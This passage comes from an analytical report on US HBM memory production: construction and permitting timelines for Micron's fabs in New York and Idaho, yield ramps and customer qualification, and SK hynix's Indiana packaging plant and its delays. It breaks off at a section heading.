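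Whether Micron poured its first concrete early also depends on the baseline. Micron said it poured more than a quarter ahead of the original plan, and Mehrotra told WRVO that "in six months, we have gained three months", measuring against a start in late 2026 or early 2027. But the November schedule had construction starting in the second quarter of 2026, which McMahon said at the time meant pouring concrete. The pour on 9 July was a few days late by that schedule. Micron gained time on its working plan but has not brought forward its public date for first wafers.

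### Construction times in the United States and Asia

VerWey's study has the broadest published comparison of fab construction times. Using an industry database, he counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 greenfield fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The world average was 682 days, or about 22 months.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
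|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

Over the whole period, the Americas were only about 12 percent slower than Taiwan, and the gap opened late. American fabs took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when they were nine months slower than Taiwanese fabs. The 918-day average comes from only 22 projects, so a few troubled ones could have raised it considerably. VerWey's averages also mix small, simple fabs with large, advanced ones, and they exclude extensions, which companies such as Samsung and TSMC often use to add capacity.

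More recent evidence points to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, which drew on the fab builder Exyte, put both US costs and building times at about twice Taiwan's. In an article whose dates are now old, TrendForce reported that TSMC's Arizona fab, Intel's Ohio fab and Samsung's Texas fab had also fallen behind their first targets. ID1's 45 months are about 50 percent longer than VerWey's American average for the 2010s, although ID1 is probably larger and more complex than most fabs in his sample.

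Comparing Micron's Singapore plant with Clay avoids one weakness of these averages, because the same company started both in the same month. In Singapore, Micron is building a two-storey NAND fab with up to 700,000 square feet of cleanroom, slightly more than a Clay fab. It plans to start producing wafers there in the second half of 2028, 29 to 35 months after groundbreaking. Clay would take 48 to 59 months if Micron keeps to its 2030 date.

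Preparing the ground at Clay before the first concrete was poured accounts for about six months of that difference. The rest is harder to attribute, because the Singapore fab stands inside an existing NAND complex, with utilities and trained staff close by, and makes flash, not DRAM. Location in Asia alone does not explain the difference, since Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's table. ID2, which also stands beside an existing plant, has almost the same planned lead time as the Singapore fab, so an established site seems to matter more than the country, if ID2 keeps to its schedule.

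### Which causes hold up

Permitting explains most of the difference in schedule between Clay and Idaho. Clay took 45 months to get from announcement to first concrete, while ID1 took 13. The planned time from first concrete to first wafers is similar for both. Of Clay's 45 months, about eight passed before Micron's first application, 30 went on the review and permits, and seven on the start of site work.

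The agencies were not responsible for all of the 30 months. Micron was cutting its spending in 2023 and had reason to delay the New York project. It also gave priority to Idaho, and later moved $1.2 billion of the federal grant there from Clay. By 2025, however, the review was clearly holding the project up. The agencies asked for more time that summer, and Micron broke ground in midwinter, a month after the Commerce Department's approval.

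Permitting explains much less of the American gap in construction times. VerWey blames permitting rules in part for slow American building, but he counts from the start of construction, which leaves out time spent on earlier permits. Some permits come later, such as those for chemicals and gases, and can delay a nearly finished plant. Local offices also process a great many permits during construction. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes officials in Malta, New York, working out of a trailer in 2022 to handle the paperwork for a GlobalFoundries fab. State and local governments issue most American environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues under 5 percent, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Even so, permits obtained during construction are unlikely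 to account for a gap of nine months.

Labour is a more plausible cause of slow construction. Building each fab at Clay will take about 4,200 workers a day during a peak of roughly six months, and the draft statement estimated that about 2,000 local workers might be available. If Micron could hire only those 2,000, the six months of peak work would take nearly 13 months. In practice, it will pay to bring in workers from other regions, including some it also needs in Idaho.

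McMahon cited labour shortages as a reason for the new schedule, but the Clay site has not yet needed its largest crews. More than 80 percent of the workers on site up to July 2026 lived in New York State. Most of them were clearing and moving earth, and hiring will be harder when Micron needs large numbers of electricians and pipefitters.

Contractors' experience may matter as much as the number of workers. Greenfield fab projects in the United States fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while the average building time there rose by 38 percent. China had 95 such projects in the 2010s and became faster. Crews that build one fab after another plausibly get better at it, but Taiwan did not steadily become faster. It built about 30 fabs in each decade, and its average time rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642. Micron has hired Bechtel, one of the largest American construction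 companies, to build the first Clay fab, so poor results there would be hard to blame on an inexperienced contractor.

The order in which Micron builds its fabs does not affect how long Fab 1 takes, but it greatly affects total output. Under both schedules, construction of Fab 2 starts only after construction of Fab 1 ends, so a delay to Fab 1 also delays Fab 2. Building in sequence lets Micron move crews from one building to the next and postpone spending. Postponing spending seems to be the main reason for spacing out the later fabs. In the draft schedule, Micron would finish Fab 2's building in late 2030 and wait almost three years to start Fab 3. Fab 4 would follow in 2039. Those gaps are too long for construction limits to explain. Micron is already overlapping construction of its two Idaho fabs, so it could shorten the gaps if it wanted the capacity sooner.

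High costs slow projects mainly by making companies hesitate to start. According to VerWey, the building accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the investment in a new fab, and most of the rest goes to tools, which cost about the same everywhere. If the building is 30 percent of the total and costs twice as much in the United States, the whole fab costs about 30 percent more. That difference gives a company reason to wait for subsidies or higher memory prices, as Micron may have done at ID1. Once construction starts, the company has reason to build quickly, because every month of delay leaves billions of dollars tied up in an unfinished plant.

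## From first wafer to qualified supply

After a contractor hands over a finished cleanroom, the owner still has to install the machines, transfer the manufacturing process from a development site, raise the yield (the share of dies that work) and persuade customers to approve the product. These jobs overlap, but together they usually keep sales small for a year or more. ID1's first wafers are due in mid-2027, so it will probably add little supply before 2028.

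### Filling the cleanroom

A DRAM fab builds a chip layer by layer. Its machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film and measure the result, then repeat these steps many times with different materials. Technicians connect each new machine to power, vacuum pumps, cooling water, gases and exhaust. Engineers then run test wafers through it until its results match those of the same model in a working fab.

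A fab's output is limited by the type of tool with the least capacity. A fab with enough etching machines for 60,000 wafers a month but enough lithography machines for only 20,000 can start only 20,000. Companies therefore add tools in balanced sets, and output rises in steps as each set is ready. This lets a fab start operating long before it is fully equipped, as Micron plans to do at Clay.

EUV lithography machines need the earliest orders. They use light with a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, so they can print in one exposure a pattern that takes older machines several. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and delivery typically takes more than a year. A machine needed in ID1 in early 2027 therefore had to be ordered by about the end of 2025, when the building's steel frame had only just gone up.

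Micron adopted EUV later than its Korean rivals, starting with its 1γ node. Shilov (2023), in *Micron to Bring EUV to Japan*, reported that a slump in the PC market and spending cuts had delayed that node from 2024 to 2025. In June 2026 Micron announced a multi-year supply agreement with ASML to cover heavier use of EUV at 1δ (one-delta), the node after 1γ, and later ones. Micron was also working with its other suppliers to deliver and install tools sooner. The agreement lowers the risk that ID1 will wait for lithography machines, although Micron has not published delivery dates or said how many machines will go to Idaho.

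Finished cleanroom space is a poor guide to supply, because a company may also choose to leave a cleanroom partly empty. Construction made up about a third of Micron's capital spending in fiscal 2026, or roughly $9 billion, and the company expects it to approach half in fiscal 2027. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, said in early December that the company is putting up buildings it can equip later as customers need the output, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*, an automatically written summary of his remarks.

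### Copying a process that works elsewhere

Engineers first develop a node at a development site, where they run small numbers of wafers to settle the temperature, pressure, timing and chemistry of every step. A production fab then has to get the same results on different machines. Intel's Copy Exactly policy requires a new fab to duplicate the original down to details such as pipe layout, because engineers cannot predict which small difference will spoil the wafers. Other chipmakers allow more variation and spend more time matching tools afterwards.

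Distance makes copying a process harder, so ID1 has an advantage because it is next to the research fab where Micron develops its nodes. NIST stressed this proximity when it announced the proposed subsidy for ID1. An engineer who finds a fault in the new line can check it against the original the same day.

Micron's choice of node also puts ID1 at a disadvantage. Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*, about a Micron webinar in October 2026, reported that 1δ will ramp in the second half of 2027, starting in Boise. *Micron zu 4F²-Zellen, neuer 1δ-Fertigung und Nutzung von High-NA EUV*, from the German site Hardwareluxx, gave the same location. The research fab in Boise does not produce in volume, so the reports most likely refer to ID1. ID1 would then be the first fab anywhere to run 1δ at scale, with no high-volume line to copy. Micron had planned to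 start 1γ in Hiroshima and Taiwan, in fabs that had been making DRAM for years.

Micron's staff in Boise will therefore have to learn a new building, new tools and a new node at once. They will have some earlier work to build on, since 1δ was already in its yield ramp by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. But a new line running tens of thousands of wafers a month may not match the yield a research fab gets on small numbers.

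### Two thousand steps and five months

Micron says its manufacturing process has about 2,000 steps and takes about five months from starting a wafer to shipping the product. That is an average of about 13 steps a day. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for a free machine.

The number of steps makes high yield hard to reach. If each of 2,000 steps independently ruined one die in 2,000, only 37 percent of the dies would survive. To raise that to 82 percent, the fab would have to cut the loss at each step to one die in 10,000. Real losses cluster in a few difficult steps, and makers can rescue some faulty dies by switching in spare rows of memory cells, but the fab still has to control every step far more tightly than its final yield suggests.

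The cycle time limits how quickly engineers can find those losses, because some faults show up only in the electrical test of the finished wafer. If the fab takes four of the five months and packaging and final testing take the rest, engineers discover a mistake made at an early step in January in May. They change the recipe and learn in September whether the change worked. They can do this four times in an 18-month ramp. A fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month also has about 240,000 in process when the first bad one reaches the test, and many of them may have the same fault.

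Engineers work around the wait by inspecting wafers between steps, running short experiments that cover only part of the process, sending urgent batches to the front of every queue, and trying several recipes in parallel on different wafers. These methods catch most simple defects within days. They help less with faults caused by interactions between steps far apart in the process, which tend to remain after a fab has fixed the easy problems.

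Micron told investors in September 2025 that 1γ had reached mature yields 50 percent faster than the node before it, and in December it claimed faster yield ramps at each successive node. It did not say what yield counts as mature, and "50 percent faster" could mean that a 12-month ramp now takes either eight months or six. Micron was describing fabs that already had trained staff and tuned tools, so the ramp at ID1 will probably be slower.

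### A worked example of a ramp

A simple model combines tools, yield and cycle time. Good dies shipped in a month equal the wafers started five months earlier, times the dies per wafer, times the share of those dies that work. The inputs below are round-number assumptions, except for Micron's five-month cycle. Micron has published neither ID1's planned wafer starts nor its yields.

- The fab starts 10,000 wafers a month at first and adds 10,000 every three months, until it reaches its planned 60,000 in month 16.
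- Each wafer holds 500 dies, about right for a large HBM die.
- Die yield begins at 30 percent and climbs to a mature 85 percent for wafers started from month 19 on.

At plan, the fab makes 60,000 × 500 × 0.85 = 25.5 million good dies a month.

| Month of wafer start | Wafers started per month | Die yield | Good dies per month (millions) | Shipped from month | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
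| 1–3 | 10,000 | 30% | 1.5 | 6 | 6% |
| 4–6 | 20,000 | 45% | 4.5 | 9 | 18% |
| 7–9 | 30,000 | 60% | 9.0 | 12 | 35% |
| 10–12 | 40,000 | 70% | 14.0 | 15 | 55% |
| 13–15 | 50,000 | 75% | 18.8 | 18 | 74% |
| 16–18 | 60,000 | 80% | 24.0 | 21 | 94% |
| 19 onwards | 60,000 | 85% | 25.5 | 24 | 100% |

By month 4 the fab is starting wafers at a third of its full rate, but it ships nothing until month 6 and less than a fifth of planned output until month 12. Output passes a quarter of plan in month 12, half in month 15 and nine-tenths in month 21. If the owner spent nine months installing the first tools, as Micron planned to do at Clay, output passes a quarter of plan about 20 months after the first tool entered the cleanroom.

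With mature yield from the first wafer, the fab would reach half of plan in month 12 instead of month 15. With every tool in place from the first day and the same slow yield learning, it would get there in month 9. So in this example, the pace of tool installation delays the fab twice as much as low yield does. This result depends on the assumed curves and would be quite different for a fab whose yield stuck at 50 percent.

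The example also fits the dates for ID1. If ID1 finishes its first wafers in July 2027 after four months in the fab, it starts them in March. On this schedule, ID1 would ship a third of its planned output from about February 2028, more than half from May and 94 percent from November. A large greenfield fab may well take longer than 18 months to reach its full rate of wafer starts, particularly if Micron delays installing tools to match demand.

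### Customers have to approve the product

The table counts good dies, but a customer will not buy them in volume until it has qualified the product. The customer tests samples against the specification, runs them at high temperature for long periods to provoke early failures, and tries them in its own system. HBM shares a package with the AI processor, so it has to work beside another company's chip. Approval usually covers a product from a particular line, so if a maker moves the same design to a new fab, the customer generally tests it again, although with fewer unknowns.

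Each product goes through qualification separately, even when the node is mature. Micron (2026) reported in June that, nine months after the 1γ node reached mature yields, one 16-gigabit memory chip made on it had begun its high-volume ramp with a large phone maker, while a 24-gigabit version was still at the sample stage with several others. Carmakers had only samples of another 1γ part.

Samsung had the best-documented delay in HBM. In February 2024 it announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack and planned to mass-produce it within months. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had not yet passed Nvidia's tests because of problems with heat and power consumption. Samsung disputed the report. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung would have to engineer a new design. According to Korean press reports, the 12-layer stack passed Nvidia's tests in September 2025,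 about 19 months after Samsung announced it. By then Samsung had fallen far behind SK hynix in HBM sales.

Samsung had cleanrooms and decades of experience making DRAM, and its delay seems to have come from the product rather than from a new fab. A new American fab could face the same kind of problem in addition to its own startup problems. Samsung's delay did not carry over to the next generation, since Bernstein estimates that the company led the HBM market by the third quarter of 2026.

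Micron's HBM4 went much better. An analyst on Micron's (2026) follow-up call in June recalled that the company was still in qualification in September 2025. Melissa Otto (2026) of S&P Global reported from an investor conference that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors in March 2026. The last part of qualification therefore took up to six months. By June the 12-layer version was ramping twice as fast as the 12-layer HBM3E had, and Micron expected it to reach mature yields significantly sooner. Micron publishes these figures to impress investors, but by then it had also shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4, which would be hard to do without customers' approval.

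Micron built HBM4 under easier conditions than ID1 will have. It made the DRAM dies on 1β, a node it had been running for years, and used fabs and packaging lines with experienced staff. The HBM4 ramp is evidence that a good design on an established process can ramp quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly a new fab can ramp a new node.

How much output a delay holds up depends on when it falls in the ramp. In the worked example, a six-month wait for customer approval after the first shipments were ready would hold up the output of months 6 to 11, which is 18 million dies, or about three weeks of full production. The maker could store most of that. An 18-month delay, close to Samsung's, would hold up 215 million dies, more than eight months of full production. Rather than let that much stock build up, the maker would cut its wafer starts or switch the line to another product,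 and the fab would reach full HBM output much later.

### The memory changes while the fab ramps

HBM changes faster than fabs do. Micron's roadmap has a new generation every year to 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026).

| HBM generation | Micron's target year | DRAM node | ID1 in that year (forecast or inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2026 | 1β | Under construction |
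| HBM4E | 2027 | 1γ | First wafers |
| HBM5 | 2028 | 1δ | Ramp |
| HBM5E | 2029 | Not announced | At or near full output |
| HBM6 | 2030 | Not announced | Mature |

A fab that opens in 2027 has to run 1γ or 1δ to compete. Micron's 1γ gives over 30 percent more bits per wafer than 1β in an ordinary 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, according to Micron's *1 gamma technology brief*, and the company expects 1δ to raise density by about another 25 percent. A 1δ wafer would then hold about 1.6 times as many bits as a 1β wafer. A new American fab running 1β would bear the cost of a new building but make about 40 percent fewer bits than if it ran 1δ.

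Choosing between the two newer nodes, 1γ and 1δ, is harder. With 1γ, Micron could copy a process that works in volume in Asia to ID1, but the HBM for that node is HBM4E. Customers will be qualifying HBM4E from Micron's Asian plants in 2027, and HBM5 would be arriving by the time ID1 reached substantial volume in 2028. With 1δ, ID1 would be ready for HBM5 in the year it launches, but Micron would have to learn a new node in a new fab. Micron's plan to start 1δ in Boise suggests that it has chosen this option, which suits the product better but carries more risk of a slow yield ramp.

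The timetable for that course looks tight. 1γ reached mature yields by September 2025, but Otto reported that Micron will ramp its first HBM on the node in 2027, more than a year later. Makers usually start a node with ordinary memory, because an HBM die needs extra steps for its vertical wires. Micron plans to begin ramping 1δ in the second half of 2027 and have HBM5 in 2028, so it would have to go from the first volume wafers to a finished HBM product in about the time it is taking to go from mature yields to HBM on 1γ.

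A five-month cycle and six months of qualification take 11 months, almost the whole interval between two generations. A fab that missed the launch of HBM5 by a year would present its HBM5 just as customers were testing HBM5E. Custom memory adds to the problem because one buyer's approval of a custom part will do little to sell it to another. Micron will offer custom versions from HBM4E on, with some of the customer's logic in the base die, and according to Tom's Hardware it now works with customers from product definition through validation.

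A fab that misses a launch need not sit idle, because older generations keep selling for years. On the June call, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said that demand across all kinds of HBM in 2027 and 2028 was well above what Micron could supply, and that customers were already asking for volumes of HBM4E before they had qualified it. A late product will sell while the shortage lasts, but in a glut customers could wait for the newest generation from a supplier they had already approved.

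Micron will also use the 1δ node to make DDR, low-power and graphics memory, so it can sell ordinary DRAM from ID1 while the fab's HBM goes through testing. That would let Micron move some of its Asian wafers to HBM and raise its total HBM output, but the added stacks would still come from Asia.

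## Building an HBM packaging plant

SK hynix announced the first HBM packaging plant in the United States, in West Lafayette, Indiana, in April 2024 and now plans to begin mass production there in the third quarter of 2029, more than five years later. The plant is taking this long even though HBM packaging takes far fewer steps than making the DRAM wafers and a packaging plant costs much less than a fab.

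### From wafer to finished stack

The vertical wires that run through an HBM stack are called through-silicon vias. The wafer fab makes them by etching thousands of narrow holes part of the way into the silicon and filling them with copper. The holes stop short of the back of the wafer, so the packaging plant has to uncover the buried copper before it can connect one die to the next. The usual order of work is:

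1. Machines form tiny solder bumps on the front of the wafer and glue it face down to a stiff carrier, because it will soon be too thin to support itself.
2. A grinder removes most of the wafer's thickness from the back. For a 16-die stack it leaves about 30 micrometres of the original 775, less than half the width of a human hair.
3. A plasma etches away a little more silicon until the ends of the copper wires stand clear. Other tools then coat the back with an insulator, polish it flat and add metal pads.
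4. The plant takes the wafer off its carrier, cuts it into dies and sets aside those that failed their electrical tests.
5. A bonding machine stacks good dies on a base die, aligning each to within a few micrometres.
6. Heat joins the bumps on one die to the pads on the next, and an insulating material fills the gaps.
7. A press moulds resin around the stacks, and a saw separates them.
8. Testers run the stacks hot to provoke early failures, then check them at full speed.

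The etching, coating and polishing in step 3 require a cleanroom and the same kinds of tools that a wafer fab uses. None of the steps needs EUV lithography, although Tom's Hardware wrote that SK hynix's new Korean packaging plant would use it.

### Three ways to bond

Makers differ most in steps 5 and 6. Samsung and Micron have used thermal compression with a non-conductive film. The plant covers the wafer with the film before cutting it into dies. The bonder then presses each die down with heat, which melts the solder and hardens the film. The pressure keeps thin dies flat, but each die occupies the bonder while its film sets.

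SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill. The bonder only tacks the dies in place, an oven melts all the solder in the stack at once, and a liquid resin then flows into the gaps and hardens. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, describes the method as better at carrying heat away than methods that use film. Heat matters because the dies at the bottom of a stack sit next to a hot processor. But very thin dies tend to warp in the oven, and taller stacks need thinner dies.

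Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. The plant polishes the copper pads and the insulator around them almost perfectly flat, presses two dies together until the surfaces stick, and heats them so that the copper fuses, leaving no gap between the dies. The HBM4 standard allows a stack 775 micrometres high. Sixteen dies of 30 micrometres take up 480, and if each of the 16 solder joints adds 10, only 135 micrometres remain for the base die and everything else. Hybrid bonding would free the 160 micrometres the joints occupy, enough for five more dies. But a speck of dust one micrometre across can keep two dies apart over an area many times its own size, so the method needs much cleaner air and surfaces than soldering does.

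The bonding method determines what equipment a new plant has to buy. A plant that packages 25,000 wafers a month and gets 425 good dies from each has to place about 350,000 dies a day. If film bonding holds each die for 10 seconds, the plant needs about 40 bonding heads running nonstop. If mass reflow takes two seconds to tack each die, the plant needs only about eight heads, but it also needs ovens and presses that can force resin into very narrow gaps. These bonding times are assumptions, but saving time on each die is the reason for melting a whole stack at once. Hybrid bonding would require more precise bonders and additional polishing and cleaning tools.

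A company has to choose its bonding method well before the building is ready. SK hynix warns investors that high-end equipment can take over a year to arrive when demand is strong. Its Indiana cleanroom should open by October 2028, so the company may have to order the first tools by autumn 2027. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026) cites a Korean report that the plant will mainly make HBM4E and its successor, HBM5. If HBM5 needs a different bonding method, SK hynix will have to leave floor space for more tools or replace some it has just installed.

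### Losses multiply with height

Losses compound with each layer in a stack, as they do with each step in a wafer fab. If each layer has an independent 99 percent chance of success, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks will be good (0.99¹²).

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

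These losses cost more than the same percentages would in a wafer fab, because a failed joint also ruins the good dies in the same stack. At a 99 percent yield per layer, a maker uses 13.5 good dies for every working 12-layer stack and 18.8 for every working 16-layer stack. If one die in 200 is faulty but passes the wafer test, the share of 12-layer stacks that work falls from 89 percent to 83 percent.

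As in a wafer fab, real failures cluster, so these figures probably overstate losses. A warped stack may have several bad joints, but it counts as only one lost stack. Spare vias in each die also save some stacks that would otherwise fail.

Yield has a large effect on how much the Indiana plant can supply. SK hynix expects the plant to handle several hundred thousand wafers a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029*. Assuming 300,000 wafers with 425 good dies each and a stacking success rate of 99 percent per layer, the plant would produce 9.4 million 12-layer stacks a year, enough for about 1.2 million accelerators with eight stacks each. With 16-layer stacks, the same wafers would supply about 850,000 accelerators, each with a third more memory. Raising the success rate per layer to 99.5 percent would produce about 6 percent more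 12-layer stacks from the same wafers.

### SK hynix in West Lafayette

SK hynix announced its plan for an American packaging plant in 2022 and meant to choose a site in the first half of 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune reported in February 2024 that the company was about to choose Indiana over Arizona, and put the investment at $15 billion. Two months later, SK hynix announced a plant and research facility costing close to $4 billion.

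The target for production stayed the same for more than two years and then moved by about one.

| Date | Event | Production target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | SK hynix announces the plant | Second half of 2028 |
| December 2024 | Commerce Department makes the CHIPS award | Second half of 2028 |
| May 2025 | City council rezones the site | Second half of 2028 |
| April 2026 | Foundation piling begins | Second half of 2028 |
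| July 2026 | SK hynix files its share prospectus | "Operations" in the second half of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Groundbreaking ceremony | Third quarter of 2029 |

The CHIPS award offered up to $458 million in grants. NIST's *SK hynix (Indiana)* lists another $500 million in available loans, while the company's prospectus puts the loans at up to $570 million. Indiana promised incentives worth about $700 million. The federal grants and state incentives together could cover about 30 percent of the $3.87 billion cost, provided SK hynix meets its milestones.

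The plan then met local opposition. The company already had an industrially zoned site in the Purdue Research Park, but in early 2025 it asked to build on 121 acres across the road, which the city had zoned for housing. A lawyer at the council hearing said only the new site would let the company design from scratch, according to WBAA's *West Lafayette city council hears pushback as they approve rezoning* (2025). Mark Lundstrom, Purdue's chief semiconductor officer, said the new site's long-term advantage was its room for expansion, according to Purdue University's *Purdue’s semiconductor leader*.

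Some residents had thought "packaging" meant putting chips in boxes. At a planning meeting in March 2025, a Purdue engineering professor who lived across from the site told them that the process was as intricate as chipmaking and used dozens of hazardous chemicals. Lundstrom agreed that the plant was a kind of fab, but he cited an estimate by SK hynix officials that it would use only about 20 percent of a full fab's processes. The planning commission voted 9–5 against the rezoning.

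The council's vote moved from 7 April to 5 May at the applicant's request, as the City of West Lafayette had said was likely in *SK hynix Rezoning Petitions Most Likely Continued to May 5* (2025). In the meantime, SK hynix and Purdue held three public meetings, and more than 2,700 people signed a petition against heavy industry on the land. The council approved the change 6–3 after a seven-hour session, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *SK Hynix project wins key zoning approval after community uproar*. As a compromise, Purdue's foundation gave up plans for supplier factories on a neighbouring 90-acre plot, which will hold offices and research instead.

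The city and county approved mass grading, or levelling of the ground, on 3 September 2025. SK hynix's *Construction Plans* scheduled the civil works application for the end of January 2026. The company also needed state permits for air pollution, stormwater and industrial wastewater. Crews began driving foundation piles in April 2026, four months before the 27 August event that Purdue called a "ceremonial groundbreaking". The company planned to begin the main buildings in October, open the cleanroom by October 2028 and start making HBM4E in the third quarter of 2029. The plant will process DRAM wafers from Korea.

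### Why the date slipped

SK hynix does not appear to have explained the delay. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US* noted that production would start about a year later than planned but gave no cause, and other coverage of the ceremony mostly reported the new date without comment.

The change may partly correct an unrealistic schedule. In its July prospectus SK hynix expected operations to begin in the second half of 2028, but its list of construction projects had the cleanroom opening in the same half-year, before the tools go in. The company could not install a bonding line, test it and reach mass production within a few months of that opening. The 2028 date had come to mean the cleanroom, while the public still took it to mean finished HBM. The earlier target had nonetheless been mass production. Purdue promised this for the second half of 2028 in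 its 2024 announcement, and SK hynix (2025) promised it to residents in a leaflet by the end of 2028.

Most of the delay seems to have arisen before construction of the main buildings began. The current plan allows 33 to 35 months from the start of that construction to mass production. At that pace, SK hynix would have had to start the main buildings in the first quarter of 2026 to make HBM by December 2028, but in that quarter it was only due to apply for its civil works permit.

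The change of site probably delayed the start of construction. It required a new zoning decision, which took until May 2025, and SK hynix had to design the plant for different land. The length of this delay is hard to estimate because the company had still not started building on the original site nine months after announcing the project. The council's postponement of its vote accounts for only one month.

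A lawsuit may still disrupt the project. Three residents sued in June 2025 to void the rezoning and have asked the court to halt construction. In May 2026 the judge declined to dismiss the case before trial and left open whether the residents have the right to sue, to be decided at the trial scheduled for December 2026. Piling continued despite the suit, and the company planned to start the main buildings before the trial.

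Low priority is a more plausible reason for the delay than lack of money. SK hynix earned 40.3 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, almost seven times the plant's budget of 5.9 trillion, and its American share sale in July raised another $26.5 billion. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* points out that the company plans to spend 1.1 quadrillion won on expansion in Korea over eight years, about 190 times as much as in Indiana. A company with so many plants to build has to ration its experienced engineers, and a small overseas project is easy to postpone. This explanation is a guess from the budgets, since SK hynix has not described the plant as a low priority.

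### Singapore and Cheongju

Micron's new HBM packaging plant in Singapore is on a much shorter schedule. Micron broke ground next to its existing factories in January 2025, planning to begin operations in 2026 and add meaningfully to its packaging capacity in calendar 2027. Its later forecast of the first half of 2027 is consistent with that plan.

SK hynix is also building a packaging plant, P&T7, in Cheongju, South Korea, where it already runs fabs and packaging lines. Work began there in April 2026, the same month as the piling in Indiana, and the company expects to finish at the end of 2027. The budget is 19 trillion won including equipment, more than three times the Indiana plant's budget.

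| Plant | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Announcement, April 2024 | Mass production, third quarter of 2029 | 63–65 |
| Indiana | Piling, April 2026 | Mass production, third quarter of 2029 | 39–41 |
| Indiana | Piling, April 2026 | Cleanroom, October 2028 | 30 |
| Cheongju P&T7 | Groundbreaking, April 2026 | Completion, end of 2027 | 20 |
| Singapore | Groundbreaking, January 2025 | Meaningful capacity, first half of 2027 | 24–29 |

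SK hynix therefore expects its Indiana building to take ten months longer than the larger Korean one. But the Korean date covers only the building, and much of the plant may stand empty at first, because Herald Business reported that large-scale spending on P&T7 would not begin until 2029. Micron's Singapore project is the better comparison for finished HBM. Micron expects it to take about a year less than SK hynix expects in Indiana, counting from the start of work on the ground.

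Both Asian plants have the advantages of an established site, but building on a new site in Korea can be slow too. SK hynix announced its fab complex at Yongin in February 2019 and started construction six years later, after disputes over compensation, water and wastewater. Korea JoongAng Daily's *A tale of two cities* (2025) contrasted these disputes with the quicker vote in West Lafayette. The company allowed about two years from the start of construction at Yongin to open the first cleanroom. It has allowed about the same time in Indiana from the start of the main buildings, although a packaging plant is much simpler to equip.

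### How quick packaging is

A packaging plant is cheaper than a fab and should be quicker to bring into production once construction starts. The Indiana plant will cost about a quarter of the $15 billion that Micron budgeted for ID1 in 2022. It should take 39 to 41 months from piling to mass production, compared with 51 to 63 months from first concrete to volume supply at ID1, although starting mass production is an easier milestone than adding noticeably to total output.

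A new packaging line should also reach good yields faster than a new wafer fab, because its engineers see the result of a change in perhaps one month instead of four. By 2029 SK hynix will probably have been making HBM4E in Korea for a year or more, and the Indiana staff can copy that process. Customers will still need to qualify stacks from the new line.

A packaging plant's time advantage over a fab nearly disappears when measured from the announcement. SK hynix's Indiana plant needs 63 to 65 months to reach mass production, and the ID1 fab needs 64 to 76 to reach volume supply. SK hynix spent 24 months between announcing its plant and driving the first piles, while ID1 took 13 months from announcement to first concrete. Choosing land, winning over neighbours and getting permits take nearly as long for a packaging plant, even though it uses a fifth of a fab's processes. Micron avoided most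 of this in Boise and Singapore by building beside its own plants.

If a company announced another HBM packaging plant at a new American site in December 2026 and took as long as SK hynix, it would begin mass production in spring 2032. Extending the West Lafayette plant might take less time, but the land that Lundstrom mentioned lies north of the plant, and any plan to build on it could face objections from the same neighbours.

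## Which comes first, wafer fabs or packaging lines

Making HBM entirely in the United States requires both a wafer fab and a packaging plant, and the two companies building there are starting with different ones. Micron is building fabs in Idaho and New York and plans to add HBM packaging later. SK hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana and will fly in DRAM wafers from Korea. If both keep to their schedules, the country will have working plants of each kind by 2030, but Micron and SK hynix are competitors and do not stack each other's dies.

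### Micron builds fabs first

In June 2025, when it raised its American investment plan to about $200 billion, Micron (2025) said it would bring HBM packaging to the United States "following the completion of the second Idaho fab". In remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Micron details new U.S. fab projects* (2025), Mehrotra instead said packaging would come "after we have established sufficient DRAM wafer scale in our U.S. operations". Micron expects the first wafers from that fab in late 2028, which gives a rough date for the first condition, but it has not said how many wafers would be sufficient to meet the second.

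Most of Micron's stated reasons favour building fabs. It expects the two Idaho fabs to gain from economies of scale and from the research fab next door, which should bring new products, including HBM, to market sooner. It also wants to make 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States, and a packaging plant would not raise that share. Micron listed two Idaho fabs, two New York fabs and the Virginia modernisation as the projects that its $6.4 billion in federal grants would support, and did not mention HBM packaging.

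Customers may also be content with this sequence. Mehrotra told investors in June 2026 that customers value Micron's American supply plans and that the long-term agreements reflect this. Even the longest of those agreements generally end in 2030, probably before Micron can stack HBM in the United States, so the American supply they cover is likely to be ordinary DRAM.

### Micron has named no site or date for packaging

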